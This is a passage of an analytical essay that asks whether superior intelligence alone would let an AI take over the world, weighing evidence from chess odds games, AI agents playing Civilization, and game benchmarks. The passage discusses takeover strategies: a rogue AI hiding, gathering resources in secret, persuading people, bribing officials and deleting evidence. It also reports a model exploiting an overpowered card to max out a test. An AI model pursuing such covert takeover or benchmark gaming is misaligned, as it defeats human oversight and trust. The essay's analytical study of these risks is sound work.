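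Kaufman estimates that in slow games, Leela without a knight would be an even match for a player rated about 2,600, and without a rook, for one rated about 2,400. With all their pieces, the best engines are rated around 3,500. If those scales are comparable, losing a knight lowers the engine's rating by about 900 points, and losing a rook instead lowers it by only 200 more. The effect of a handicap doesn't grow in proportion to its size, so even in chess it would be risky to extrapolate from a small handicap to a large one.

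The odds engines seriously weaken titotal's original result by showing that his nine wins came mostly from how badly Stockfish plays without a queen. In late 2024, Leela without a queen performed at between 2,000 and 2,700 on the Lichess scale, depending on the speed of the game. titotal's better Lichess rating was 1,600. Even at 2,000, the formula gives him an expected score of about 9%, compared with the 90% he got against Stockfish. This estimate is rough, because the formula was designed for games with equal pieces, and he might do better with unlimited time.

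His general point still holds, because a large enough handicap will defeat the engine against a competent opponent. In March 2025 Kaufman estimated that a typical international master would still beat Leela if it started without its queen and each side had five minutes plus three seconds a move. The handicap required is much bigger than most chess players would have guessed a few years ago.

### Thirty seconds in StarCraft

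Hoel expects skill to matter less in games more complicated than chess. His example, in a 2021 essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, is StarCraft, a computer strategy game in which both players gather resources, build bases and send out armies without taking turns. He grants that a superintelligence would win from an equal start. But if it had to begin 30 seconds late, he thinks great human players would probably beat it consistently. It might think 100 times faster than they do, but its workers and factories would run at the same speed as theirs.

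Hoel gives no results from actual games for this thought experiment. How much a late start matters depends on how fast each side can grow. If both players' income doubles every two minutes, a 30-second lead gives the human about 19% more income at any given moment. If the superintelligence instead manages its economy well enough to grow 20% faster, it catches up three minutes after the human began. The human can still win by attacking before then, and a good player would probably try.

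The chess results are a reason to be wary of guesses like Hoel's. For decades, chess players thought it obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any engine in a slow game, but the Jerusalem players mostly failed to. Hoel's other chess example, in which a superintelligence has only its king and pawns and loses even to a weak player, is more convincing. The disagreement is over which of these cases an AI at the start of a takeover would resemble.

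One of titotal's readers drew the opposite lesson from games without turns, arguing that Stockfish has to wait while its opponent thinks, but an AI in the real world could make a thousand moves for each human one. This is true of sending messages or breaking into computers, but much less true of building a factory, where Hoel's point about the speed of the game applies.

### What odds games leave out

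Odds games measure how much missing material a player's skill can make up for when the rules and starting position are fixed and both players know they are playing. Several of titotal's readers thought these conditions made chess a poor guide to the real world. Their first objection was about size. Chess has far more possible moves than noughts and crosses, where extra intelligence is no help, and the real world has far more still. One reader compared people in the real world to a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and still forgets the rules. If he is right, a superintelligence could overcome a far greater handicap in the world than on a chessboard.

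A larger game gives a skilled player more good moves to find, but the player must also be able to recognise them. Another reader replied that people act in the world under great uncertainty, so a lead in intelligence may help only on average over a long time and might not decide a single contest. Go has many more possible moves than chess, and one commenter said from experience that KataGo can give the world's best players a head start of three or four stones and have an even game. But nobody knows how many Go stones are equivalent to a rook, so this doesn't show whether skill can overcome a bigger disadvantage in the larger game.

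A more damaging objection is that a real agent doesn't have to start the game while it is behind. titotal imagines people discovering a rogue AI early and sending a missile to its server farm. His readers answered that an intelligent AI would cooperate, make allies and gather resources in secret until it was no longer behind. A chess player has no such option, since overturning the board counts as a loss. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective added that staying alive is much easier than conquering the world, so an AI might do better to find a safe niche and avoid the fight.

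This is the weak version of the sufficiency claim, and odds games can't refute it. They provide little support for it either, because Leela never has to hide its pieces or persuade anyone to give it more. An AI might also be much better than people at concealment and persuasion, but we couldn't infer that from its chess results.

People also have options that chess doesn't allow. A government, for example, can change the rules when it is losing, provided it notices in time. One reader argued that human institutions would be easy to topple, citing Operation Bernhard, in which Nazi Germany forged British banknotes. Another replied that Britain could have issued more secure notes and used tax and bank records to restore people's wealth to its level before the forgeries spread.

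People can also get help from other machines. Kaufman refused to pay anyone he suspected of using an engine, and he restricted his challenge to strong players partly because weaker ones would almost certainly have to cheat to win. titotal similarly suggests that a less intelligent AI with more resources, under human control, might defeat a more intelligent rogue AI.

Leela's developers could also lose games without serious consequences. By December 2025 its odds versions had played over a million games online, and the developers used the results to choose networks and adjust settings. In Jerusalem, Leela still lost five of its 31 games without a rook. That is a remarkable result for a chess engine, but a one-in-six chance of losing would be a serious risk for an AI with only one attempt.

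## Language models playing Civilization

Leela's developers trained it for chess, and it can play nothing else. Other researchers have had general-purpose language models play Civilization without training them for it. These games come closer to testing the sufficiency claim, because the models have broad knowledge and some skill at reasoning but have learned about Civilization mostly from text.

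In the CivRealm study, one of the first attempts, both agents trained by reward and language models struggled to survive a full game, according to *Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng et al., 2025). The agents trained by reward built too many units, because units raised their score immediately, and neglected expansion. The language models planned better but couldn't reliably defend their cities, balance their economies or handle a crisis.

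### Sharing the work with the game's own code

By the middle of a game of Civilization V, a player may have ten cities and fifty units to direct. Vox Deorum leaves that work to Vox Populi, a free modification of the game with greatly improved computer players. Each turn, the language model reads a written report on the game and chooses which victory to aim for, what to research, which policies to adopt and how friendly or deceptive to be. Vox Populi's code then moves the units and runs the cities to carry out those choices. The code normally takes these instructions from its own strategic module, so Vox Deorum could replace that module with a language model without changing anything else.

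The team ran 2,327 complete four-player games. Ordinary Vox Populi players held three of the seats. The fourth player's strategist was the built-in module in 919 games, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in 983, and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 in 425.

Both models survived about as often as the module, at about 97%, and won almost as often. After adjusting for the civilization each player drew, the team estimated that GPT-OSS-120B's win rate was 2.65 percentage points below the module's and GLM-4.6's was 1.61 points below. Neither difference is statistically significant. The plausible range for GPT-OSS-120B, calculated from its p-value, is from about 6.5 points worse to about one point better, so the study had enough games to rule out a large advantage for that model.

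Which civilization a player happened to get mattered much more. Playing as Songhai raised a player's win rate by about 32 points compared with the average civilization, and playing as Babylon lowered it by 19.

The models did play differently from the module. GPT-OSS-120B strongly preferred conquest, and its chance of a domination victory was about 31 percentage points higher than the module's, while its chance of a culture victory was 23 points lower. The team also calls the models stubborn, because GPT-OSS-120B changed strategy 34 times per 100 turns and GLM-4.6 only 14 times, compared with 52 for the module. This may not have been a fault, since the module didn't win significantly more games. A clearer mistake was that the models, while losing, sometimes chose a setting called "WinningWars", which makes the code attack more. They also wasted resources on wars with enemies too far away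 to matter much.

GLM-4.6 has three times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-OSS-120B, but it did no better. This gives critics of the sufficiency claim weak evidence that extra intelligence doesn't help, because a model's size is only a rough guide to its ability, and we can learn little about a far better model by comparing two mid-sized ones.

The models also had very little memory. Each report covered the current state of the game, events since the last turn, and the model's previous decision with its reasons. A human player would also remember older plans, such as why they had spent 40 turns preparing an invasion. The models didn't carry lessons from one game to the next either, which is one of the gaps *SAGA* (2026) tries to fill.

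### Rating the strategists

Two separate tests of AI systems are called CivBench, one for Civilization V and one for Civilization VI. For the Civilization V test, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the Vox Deorum system to compare seven language models over 307 eight-player games.

A game can last hundreds of turns but produces only one winner, so 307 games give 307 wins spread across all the players. A player who nearly wins gets the same zero as one who collapses early. To get more information from each game, the team estimated every player's chance of winning on every turn.

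They did this by training a small neural network on finished games, including 194 that the built-in players played among themselves. For each turn, the network compares the players on 23 measures, such as technologies, cities, votes and military strength, and predicts who will win. The team then averaged each player's estimates over the game, giving later turns more weight, and adjusted for the civilization the player had drawn. Finally, they converted the players' standings into Elo ratings, with the built-in module at 1500.

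The game's own score predicted the winner well only when the winner won by conquest, though it would have been simpler to use. A player close to a science victory may have a modest score. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) reports the same weakness in eight strategy games.

The network's estimates aren't perfect either. In 146 of the 551 games that the team used to build and check it, the player it ranked strongest over the whole game did not win. The team corrected the standings to put the winner first, and found that the order of the ratings hardly changed without this correction.

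No model was reliably better than the built-in module, which was rated 1500. Kimi K2.5, an open model, had the highest rating at 1503, which gives it an expected score of 50.4% against the module under the Elo formula. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen 3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 had best ratings between 1491 and 1497, too close to 1500 to distinguish them from the module.

The team also tested a control that chose technologies and policies at random and left nearly every other strategic setting at its default. Its rating was 1339, which gives it an expected score of 28% against the module. Strategy therefore matters in this setup, and the models clearly made useful strategic choices. It is impressive that they matched the module, because they had little more than a short set of instructions, while the module is the product of more than a decade of work by people who know the game well.

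It is hard to say how much better a superb strategist would do, because every player relied on the same code to move its units and no human expert has a rating on this scale. If an expert with the same controls reached 1800, the expected score against the module would be 85%, and the models would have a lot of room to improve. If the expert reached only 1510, the models would already be close to the limit of what strategy can achieve through those controls, and a superintelligence would face the same limit.

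The ratings by type of victory hint at room for improvement. In the 15 cases where MiniMax M2.5, working from the full report, mainly pursued a diplomatic victory, its rating was well above 1600. Yet it usually pursued a cultural victory. It may have been choosing badly, or it may have turned to diplomacy only when it already had plenty of votes, in which case choosing diplomacy more often wouldn't have helped.

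The models changed their target victory between two and six times in a typical game, compared with about 20 times for the module. They usually switched when their estimated chance of winning was already below 12.5%, an equal share among eight players. They seem to have reacted to trouble instead of anticipating it, though a player who is doing well has less reason to change course.

### When briefings help and when they hurt

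Half of the language-model players in the Civilization V CivBench worked from briefings, while the rest read the full report on the game themselves. For the briefed players, GPT-OSS-120B, one of the weaker models, first read the detailed sections on cities, armies and events and wrote three summaries covering the military, the economy and diplomacy. These players still saw an overview of the game and could tell GPT-OSS-120B what to concentrate on. The underlying information was the same for both groups.

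The ratings moved a lot, and in both directions. The percentages in brackets are expected scores against the built-in module:

| Strategist | Full report | Briefings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1436 (41%) | 1503 (50%) | +67 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1421 (39%) | 1496 (49%) | +75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 (50%) | 1398 (36%) | −99 |

The gap between the near-random control and the built-in module is 161 points, and Sonnet 4.5 lost the equivalent of about 60% of that gap just by reading summaries.

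Chen and colleagues don't have a firm explanation. A weak briefer may leave out details that a strong strategist would have used, while a strategist that gets lost in long reports may gain more from the summary than it loses. In the Vox Deorum games, the text for a single turn could reach 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of a novel. This explanation would fit the table, where the two models that did worse with the full report improved with briefings and the best one declined. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and MiniMax M2.5 hardly changed.

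Sonnet 4.5 also focused more on a single goal with briefings, pursuing a science victory 78% of the time, compared with 65% with the full report. The two versions played in the same games and hindered each other, since both usually pursued a science victory.

The 99-point difference may also shrink with more data. Sonnet was expensive to run and played only 28 games, while some ratings took 50 or 60 games to settle. Qwen's rating with the full report started around 1550 after a few good games and then fell by more than 100 points.

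Even so, an agent that directs others will usually depend on their summaries. A superintelligence running a large operation through cheaper AI systems or hired people could be in Sonnet's position, making excellent decisions based on poor descriptions of the situation. It could read the raw data itself or build systems that brief it better, but it would first have to notice that the summaries left something out.

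### Giving every order in Civilization VI

In the Civilization VI CivBench by Andrews and colleagues, a language-model agent gets no such help with the units. It founds cities, moves soldiers, negotiates treaties and chooses research through 76 tools, and it reads the results as text. A full game takes thousands of tool calls and two to eight hours, and costs $31 to $229 in fees.

The agents played 19 of the 23 games in the baseline scenario, Ground Control. It uses a single large continent and the "Prince" difficulty setting, at which the computer players get no bonuses. Claude Opus 4.6 won two of these games and Gemini 3.1 Pro won one, all three by science victory. GPT-5.4 won none of its six, and Kimi K2.5 lost its only game. The agents played the other four games on a snowflake-shaped map where only military victory was possible, and lost them all.

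Three wins in 19 games is about 16%, but with so few games the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 40%. The differences between the models could easily be due to luck.

The researchers also gave each agent a playbook of more than 200 lines, which they had improved over ten earlier games. Its advice includes having four or five cities by turn 100 and not letting gold pile up without a purpose. Claude, GPT and Gemini met the city target on average, so their defeats don't seem to come from failing to expand.

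A more distinctive problem was that the agents rarely looked at what their rivals were doing. A person playing Civilization sees the map, scores and warnings without asking, but an agent in this test knows only what it requests. The playbook includes a reminder of this and an instruction to check every player's progress towards victory every 20 turns, but the agents checked only every 30 to 75 turns. All strategic monitoring made up only 1% to 2% of their tool calls, depending on the model, excluding routine calls such as ending the turn.

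In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed, at least 20 turns before the game ended, that a rival was threatening to win. In eight of them, the agent never checked during the last 20 turns. Four of those eight defeats were GPT-5.4's, three were Claude's and one was Gemini's.

This failure can't explain most of the losses, because the agent did check in the other 12. Twenty turns may be too few to stop a rival who has been building towards victory for 200, and an agent that sees the danger still needs armies, spies or votes to counter it. Andrews and colleagues don't claim that more checking would have won games.

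### France's quiet culture victory

Liam Wilkinson, one of the benchmark's two lead authors, describes a game of this kind in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*. By the middle of the game, the AI appeared to be winning. Its trade network dominated the map, it had allies on every border, and a diplomatic victory was within reach.

Meanwhile, France was approaching a culture victory. French culture had been spreading into every city on the map for about a hundred turns before the AI detected it, and by then there was no peaceful way left to stop France. Every countermeasure the AI tried was broken, including the tools it had built to respond, so it turned to nuclear weapons.

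A player following the playbook's advice would have checked on its rivals about five times during those hundred turns. At the rates in the 23 benchmark games, it would have checked one to three times. Culture also builds up gradually, so responding would have been easiest early on, when a single check would have shown only that France was doing rather well. To act on that, the AI would have needed to estimate where France would be in a hundred turns.

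Wilkinson's AI played well in the areas it monitored. It had outbuilt and outearned every rival, but it nearly lost to a threat it could have looked up. Broken tools also contributed to the near loss. The AI eventually identified the threat and tried several sensible responses, but a human player in its position could have used working controls.

One game chosen for a blog post can't show how often this happens. The choice of weapon may be less unusual, since Chen and colleagues cite some models' "hyper-focus on nuclear weapons" as one reason not to use similar systems for real-world decisions.

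### Plans that the agents didn't carry out

The agents in the Civilization VI tests kept a diary, in which the playbook asked them to write their plans for the next five to ten turns. Andrews and colleagues compared 142 of these commitments, from 13 games, with what the agents then did. They gave one point for each commitment the agent carried out within ten turns and half a point for each it carried out partly. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48%, GPT-5.4 63% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 66%.

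The forgotten plans included founding a second city, building campuses (the districts that produce science) in new cities, and checking progress toward victory. More time helped only a little, and after 20 turns the agents had carried out 54% of their commitments fully and another 18% partly.

Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the commitments. One of the researchers independently scored 100 of them and agreed with it on 92, so the numbers are probably about right. They are harder to interpret, because an agent that plans to send settlers east and then finds an enemy army there should change its plan, but this measure would count the change as a failure. Some of the roughly 40% of commitments that were not kept must therefore reflect good judgement, though it is hard to see how forgetting to check on rivals could.

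Claude also had the lowest score for following its plans and the most wins. There were only three wins in total, so this could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that following a plan determines who wins.

The gap still matters for arguments about takeover, because they often assume that an agent able to think of a plan will carry it out. A small chance of forgetting each step adds up over a long plan, as in Barak and Edelman's example of long tasks. In Civilization, the agent can go back and finish a forgotten step, usually losing a few turns. An agent attempting a takeover may not get that chance if it forgets to delete the evidence.

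### What the games leave out

The agents won three of 19 games on Prince, where a practised human player would probably win most games. But that player would use the normal screen, and Andrews and colleagues tested neither humans using the text tools nor a simple script that followed the playbook. Without these comparisons, we can't tell whether the agents are poor strategists or whether anyone would struggle to run an empire by sending text queries.

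The human advice makes the results harder to interpret in the other direction. Before the researchers introduced the playbook and the rest of their final setup, only four of 19 trial games reached a natural end. They changed several things at once, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the advice. The models' training data also probably included many of the guides and forum posts written about Civilization VI over the past decade, so some of their skill came from the experience of human players.

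Finally, developers have released considerably stronger models since these games. The Civilization VI games took place in April 2026, and the Civilization V comparison included older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither team reports any games with the newer models, so the losses are much weaker evidence about how today's best models would do than about the models that played.

### Intelligence, attention or interface

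The best evidence that the interface is to blame is that different briefings on the same game changed a model's rating by up to 99 points. Wilkinson's broken tools also support this explanation. But the Civilization V models received every player's progress towards victory in their regular reports, without having to request it, and still only matched the built-in module. A better view of the game doesn't seem to be enough on its own, although these were different models playing a different game.

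If the interface is the main problem, the strong version of the sufficiency claim is doubtful, because an agent can't recover what a report leaves out by thinking harder about it. The weak version could still be true, because an agent can improve its view of the world by buying data, installing sensors or hiring informants. Wilkinson's AI built some of its own tools, but they failed when it needed them. An agent that gets only one attempt has to test such tools before the emergency, and testing them risks drawing attention.

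Attention is harder to separate from intelligence. Deciding what to look at is part of choosing good actions, so an agent that forgets to check on France has made an unintelligent choice. But a few lines of code could make the check every 20 turns. Andrews and colleagues suggest scheduled checks like this but haven't tested them. A fault with such a simple remedy is poor evidence about what much more capable systems will do.

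It does undermine the weak version's assumption that a capable agent will gather the information it needs. These agents could get the information with a tool call and had written advice to do so, but often didn't. Scheduled checks won't solve the problem everywhere, either. A program can check all six victory conditions in Civilization VI, but someone planning a takeover must also think of what to check.

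The agents may instead have lost because they planned badly. The 12 defeats in which they saw the threat and failed to stop it fit this explanation, as does their habit of attacking more while losing a war. This explanation is compatible with the sufficiency claim, whose defenders never said that today's models were intelligent enough to win. If it is right, they should expect better models to win far more often under the same conditions. If models kept improving at mathematics and programming but not at Civilization, this would suggest that something other than intelligence was holding them back, or that the setup left little room for improvement.

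Finding out would not cost much. By the formula used for the voters in the election example, about 26 games per model would be enough to tell a 16% win rate from a 50% one. At the prices Andrews and colleagues paid, those games would cost between $800 and $6,000 per model. A similar number of games played by human volunteers using the text tools would show how much of the difficulty comes from the interface.

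## What practice adds: learning from outcomes in games

The language models in those games had learned about Civilization from text but had hardly practised playing it. To measure what practice adds, you need to compare players who differ mainly in how much they have practised. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* makes nearly that comparison in Freeciv, the free Civilization-style game that CivRealm also uses.

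### When the leader is in the worse position

Freeciv shows a running score for every player, based on things like citizens, technologies, wonders and culture. A scoreboard trap is a pair of positions in which the one with the higher current score leads to the worse outcome. To find traps, the researchers saved games partway through, had the built-in players finish each one eight times, and averaged the final scores.

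Suppose position A has a score of 14 on turn 40, while position B has 11 because its player has spent more on settlers. Replays from A end with an average of 40 points (standard error 2), and replays from B average 52 (standard error 3). The combined error is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6, and the researchers count a pair only if the averages differ by more than twice that. The difference here is 12, so the pair counts as a trap. If B had averaged 45, they would have left the pair out, because luck could explain a difference of 5.

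In Freeciv, 26% of the pairs counted were traps. The rate was 8% in backgammon, 16% in chess (using the value of the pieces as the score) and 68% in Othello, where a player with many discs early on often runs short of good moves. In Freeciv, the rate fell from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last.

These pairs came from different games, so a player with a low score might have had better land. But the researchers also compared games that their own AI agents played from the same start. In those games, the player who was ahead on a given turn up to turn 69 finished behind about a fifth of the time.

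### Having the facts without knowing their value

The researchers gave five leading language models written descriptions of pairs of positions and asked which would turn out better. The models chose correctly in 26% to 34% of trap pairs and 79% to 82% of ordinary pairs. GPT-6 Astra, the newest, did best on the traps. When the researchers added a warning that the visible score could mislead, accuracy on the traps rose only to between 32% and 38%.

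The researchers selected these pairs for having a misleading score, so an accuracy below 50% on them is less bad than it sounds. If 26% of all pairs are traps, someone who always picks the higher score gets 74% right overall, missing every trap and no ordinary pairs. At the accuracies above, Astra would get about 69%. It usually agreed with the score, and when it disagreed, it was wrong more often than right.

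In Othello, GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake. It chose correctly in 81% of the traps but only 49% of the ordinary pairs. It may have learned from texts about Othello that an early lead in discs is bad, and then applied that advice too widely.

### Outcomes against opinions

The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge positions, using 10,800 pairs with known outcomes. Its accuracy on new trap pairs rose from 26% to 77.5%, and it got 88% of ordinary pairs right.

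Any training on thousands of Freeciv positions might have helped, even without the outcomes. So the researchers trained two copies of the small model on the same 3,592 pairs. One copy learned which position in each pair had done better in the games, and the other learned which one GPT-5.6 Sol preferred. On new trap pairs, the first copy was right 61.0% of the time and the second 39.1%.

This comparison matters more than the 77.5%, because the two copies started with the same abilities, saw the same positions and learned by the same method. Learning from a record of what had happened helped more than learning from the judgments of GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model. GPT-5.6 Sol got only 33% of the test traps right, and the copy that learned from it picked up much the same bias. At least for today's models, a large lead in general ability didn't make up for the lack of outcome data, which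 is evidence against the strong version of the sufficiency claim.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers trained each copy only once, and the uncertainty ranges, 48% to 68% and 24% to 48%, meet at 48%. The ranges don't overlap at each copy's best point in training, where the accuracies are 69% and 44%. GPT-5.6 Sol also labeled each training pair in only one order, although a model's answer can depend on which position comes first. Asking it about each pair in both orders might have produced better labels.

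The judge still got 69% of the traps right with every score hidden, but only 11% when it was shown nothing but the scores. The useful evidence was therefore in the descriptions of cities, technologies, gold and units. The leading models could read these descriptions too, but couldn't tell how much those things would be worth 80 turns later.

Training on outcomes alone wasn't enough either. A version of the small model that learned to predict the final score instead of comparing two positions got 52% of traps right, while the judge got 69% of the same pairs. When training could change all of the model's parameters, the model memorised the examples and did no better than guessing on new traps. Adding pairs beyond about 7,000 didn't help.

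The judge's training also carried over poorly to a different set of Freeciv rules. Its accuracy on traps fell to 59%, and its lead over Astra, which scored 49%, could easily be chance. On ordinary pairs under those rules, the judge scored 74%, while the same small model without any training scored 82%.

### From judging to playing

Next, the researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-8B, to play the game. It first practised from positions with 20 turns left, then 40, then 80, and finally played full games of 120 turns. Each stage took 768 games, so it played about 3,000 in all, most of them starting partway through. The researchers compared several ways of rewarding it:

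| Reward during training | Gain in the stage with 80 turns left | Final score in full games |
|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 5.0 | 23.2 |
| Running score | 0.8 | 23.3 |
| Judge | 8.9 | 21.3 |
| Final score early in the game, judge later | not tested | 23.4 |

The judge helped most in the middle of the game, where traps are common and it can recognise them. Over full games, adding the judge gave no clear improvement over using the final score alone. One reason is that even a judge trained on thousands of outcomes ranked early positions poorly. For turns 10 to 29, the correlation between its ranking and the final result was only about 0.1, compared with about 0.35 for the running score. The running score also ranked the agent's own positions better than the judge did at every later stage, because most of what earns points early still earns them at the end.

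Practice had a much larger effect than the choice of reward. The untrained model scored 7.4 in full games, or 13.2 with the best of five systems that guided it with elaborate prompts. Every trained version scored above 21. Rivals destroyed the untrained player in 30% of games and the version that learned from final scores in 4%. Some of the improvement came from learning the controls, since the share of invalid orders fell from 6% to 0.3%.

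### Whose outcomes, and how many

Because the built-in players finished the replays, a "better" position usually means one that is better for a player of their skill. An expert might win from a position where the built-in players would lose, and a language model that judged that position by expert play would get the wrong answer in this test. The judge also learned from games the agent finished itself, but the agent was not an expert either.

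The replays are harder to reproduce outside a game. The researchers had eight outcomes for each of 2,900 positions, from more than 23,000 completed games. Nobody can rerun an election, so an AI planning to win one has a single outcome for each past contest and can't tell from that outcome alone whether the winner had the better campaign or better luck.

### Practice as a kind of thinking

Earlier game-playing programs needed far more practice. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone, played about 44 million games against itself in nine hours. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. In 2019 DeepMind said that versions of AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, had first learned from human games and then each played the equivalent of up to 200 years. OpenAI's team of five Dota 2 bots played 180 years' worth of games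 a day, according to downes.ca, and one version trained for four weeks, which at that rate is more than 5,000 years of play.

A defender of the strong version can claim AlphaZero as an example. The rules of chess already determine the result of every sequence of moves, so AlphaZero learned nothing about the world outside the computer from practice. This kind of self-play is closer to thinking than to experiment. Because Freeciv's code is public, a superintelligence could likewise run thousands of games before making its first move, or perhaps work out the important results without running any.

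Simulated practice only works if the agent has the rules. Nobody has a program that can correctly determine the result of a coup. An AI could write one, but its simulated generals would behave as the AI already expected generals to behave. If those expectations were wrong, a million simulated coups would not reveal the error. The problem is smaller for physical systems whose laws are known.

Where the rules are known, thinking can even work better than practice. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows* describes research on programs trained to play Nim, a game in which players take turns removing matchsticks from piles. After heavy training, the programs still missed winning moves, and on larger boards their predictions were close to random.

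Mathematicians have had a complete solution to Nim since 1901, and someone who works it out needs no practice. In the version where whoever takes the last match wins, the method is to write the size of each pile as a sum of different powers of two, then leave the opponent a position in which every power appears an even number of times. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the sums are 2+1, 4 and 4+1. Only the 2 appears an odd number of times, so the player takes two matches from the first pile.

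### Five games instead of millions

Language models can start from the written experience of human players, and some now improve within a few games. In *SAGA*, a language model reviews each finished Freeciv game and writes down which decisions led to the result. Before the next game, it turns its latest reviews (up to four) into advice for itself. Its score rose from 57 to 90 over five games, with no change to the model's parameters.

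The researchers added the same reviews to competing systems. Two systems' scores rose, from 31 to 81 and from 35 to 80, while a third's fell from 23 to 17, which the researchers attribute to its poor method of retrieving memories. The competing systems' scores varied widely from game to game. In ten games played without lessons from earlier ones, SAGA averaged 60.7 with a standard deviation of 14, so a score of 90, about two standard deviations higher, is probably not just luck.

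All five games used the same map, so some of the advice may have been useful only on that map. SAGA also did better in its fifth game than in its first on each of four maps, but each map had its own series of games, so these results don't show how well advice from one map would work on another.

Feedback during the game also mattered. SAGA normally reviews its goals every six turns. Without these reviews, its average score fell to 45.1 and it discovered fewer than half as many technologies, because it kept abandoning research partway through.

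### An unfamiliar board game

Civilization is famous, so a model that improves at it may be recalling advice it has read. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, based its EBR-bench test on a more obscure game, Earthborne Rangers. The player builds a deck of cards, explores a wilderness and tries to complete objectives. The test has 21 objectives and covers the first five days of the game, which take an experienced person two to four hours.

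Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each played the game up to 30 times. They could take notes and were told that only the last fifth of their games would count, but they didn't improve.

They didn't use the practice games well. Although a bad result wouldn't have counted against them, they tried few of the 32 basic kinds of deck. They also took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. Each point removes a card from the deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty, so they had about half as many rounds as the expert. Even an expert's strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

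Epoch then paid 15 people with varying experience of the game to play under similar conditions for up to 60 hours each. Two dropped out early, and the best of the others completed all 21 objectives. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, leading models now do better on average than the median person and occasionally match the best player.

GPT-6 Astra accounted for the biggest jump. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October that it got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch has since banned the card because it lets a player skip much of what the test is meant to measure. The ban makes sense for a test of learning, but in a real conflict there may be nobody to prohibit such an exploit.

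A model can also score high by playing well from the start, so Epoch AI measures learning by comparing a model's score after eight practice games with its score without practice. In Epoch's July report, the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three.

The comparison with people's gains is less clear. Epoch measures people's learning by subtracting their score in the first two games from their score in the last two, so those who treated the first games as exploration would appear to have learned more than they did. An outside auditor, Generality Labs, thought that the test's setup held the models back, and found that the models left contradictions in their notes. Epoch agreed that the test probably doesn't show the most the models can learn, but refused to make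 them tidy their notes, since keeping good notes is part of the skill.

### Does a more capable model need less practice?

Defenders of the sufficiency claim can reply that a superintelligence would need much less practice than today's models. The most direct evidence comes from ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 long tasks in areas such as science, software and mathematical proof. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours and can submit attempts for scoring during that time.

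To separate learning from prior knowledge, the researchers picked 18 tasks on which different models' first attempts scored about the same, then measured how much each model improved in two hours. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, improved about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. Across the leading models, the two-hour improvement doubled roughly every three months. A larger share of the newer models' attempts improved their best score, so more frequent attempts don't explain the growth. Scores can't exceed 100, so the doubling can't continue for long on this measure.

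Newer models still needed the feedback. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 when it worked continuously for 12 hours, compared with 36.1 when it restarted every two hours and kept its best result. Gains slowed with more practice. Across all 134 tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve.

Most attempts failed even when an agent was learning. In one task, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce the published analysis of a gravitational wave. It submitted 224 versions, and only 27 made a noticeable improvement. A laboratory can tolerate the other 197 when the task is analysing old data, but somebody would probably notice an agent making that many failed attempts to bribe officials.

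Astra has gone further in simple worlds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test made of small puzzle games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who solved the level, and on average it used about half as many. It did this with memory features that OpenAI designed for it, and scored 99.9%. In ARC Prize's standard setup, where it had to rely on its own notes, its best score was 62.7%.

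These results support the weak version, because more capable models get more out of each attempt and can sometimes learn a new game with less experience than a person. But the puzzle games always respond to an action the same way, and EdgeBench scores a failed attempt and lets the agent try again. An agent in the world may also have to wait for feedback. If a superintelligence could learn from two national elections what a human strategist learns from twenty, it would still have to wait years for the second.

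## Science and engineering: what has to wait for experiments

Many takeover stories depend on technology that nobody has built yet. The AI in Yudkowsky's story needs molecular-scale machinery, and the one in his book with Soares needs a new virus. An AI with such a plan has to do the research first, and most research involves waiting for cells to grow, materials to fail or instruments to arrive.

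### Thinkism

In *Thinkism*, Kelly (2008), the founding executive editor of Wired, used the title word to name the belief that anyone who thinks well enough about a problem can solve it. He was responding to a story about the first days after AI overtakes people. Within hours in the story, the AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power and solves protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. It then takes nearly the same steps as the AI in Yudkowsky's beaker example, and two days later it can start building nanotechnology.

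Kelly predicts that "not much" will happen the day after such an AI appears. He argues that nobody could find out how cells age by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because it doesn't contain enough data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

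Kelly has no doubt that a superhuman AI would accelerate science, so he is arguing against the strong version of the sufficiency claim. His argument doesn't justify his conclusion that we can relax, because an AI that needed five years of laboratory work could still take over after that.

In 2017 Kelly extended the argument to intelligence itself. He wrote that inventing a better mind also takes data and trial and error, so an AI couldn't create a smarter successor by thinking alone. This is a weaker example, because experiments on AI run on computers and an AI could perform them itself. But training a large model still takes a lot of time and expensive hardware.

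### Inventions that people overlooked

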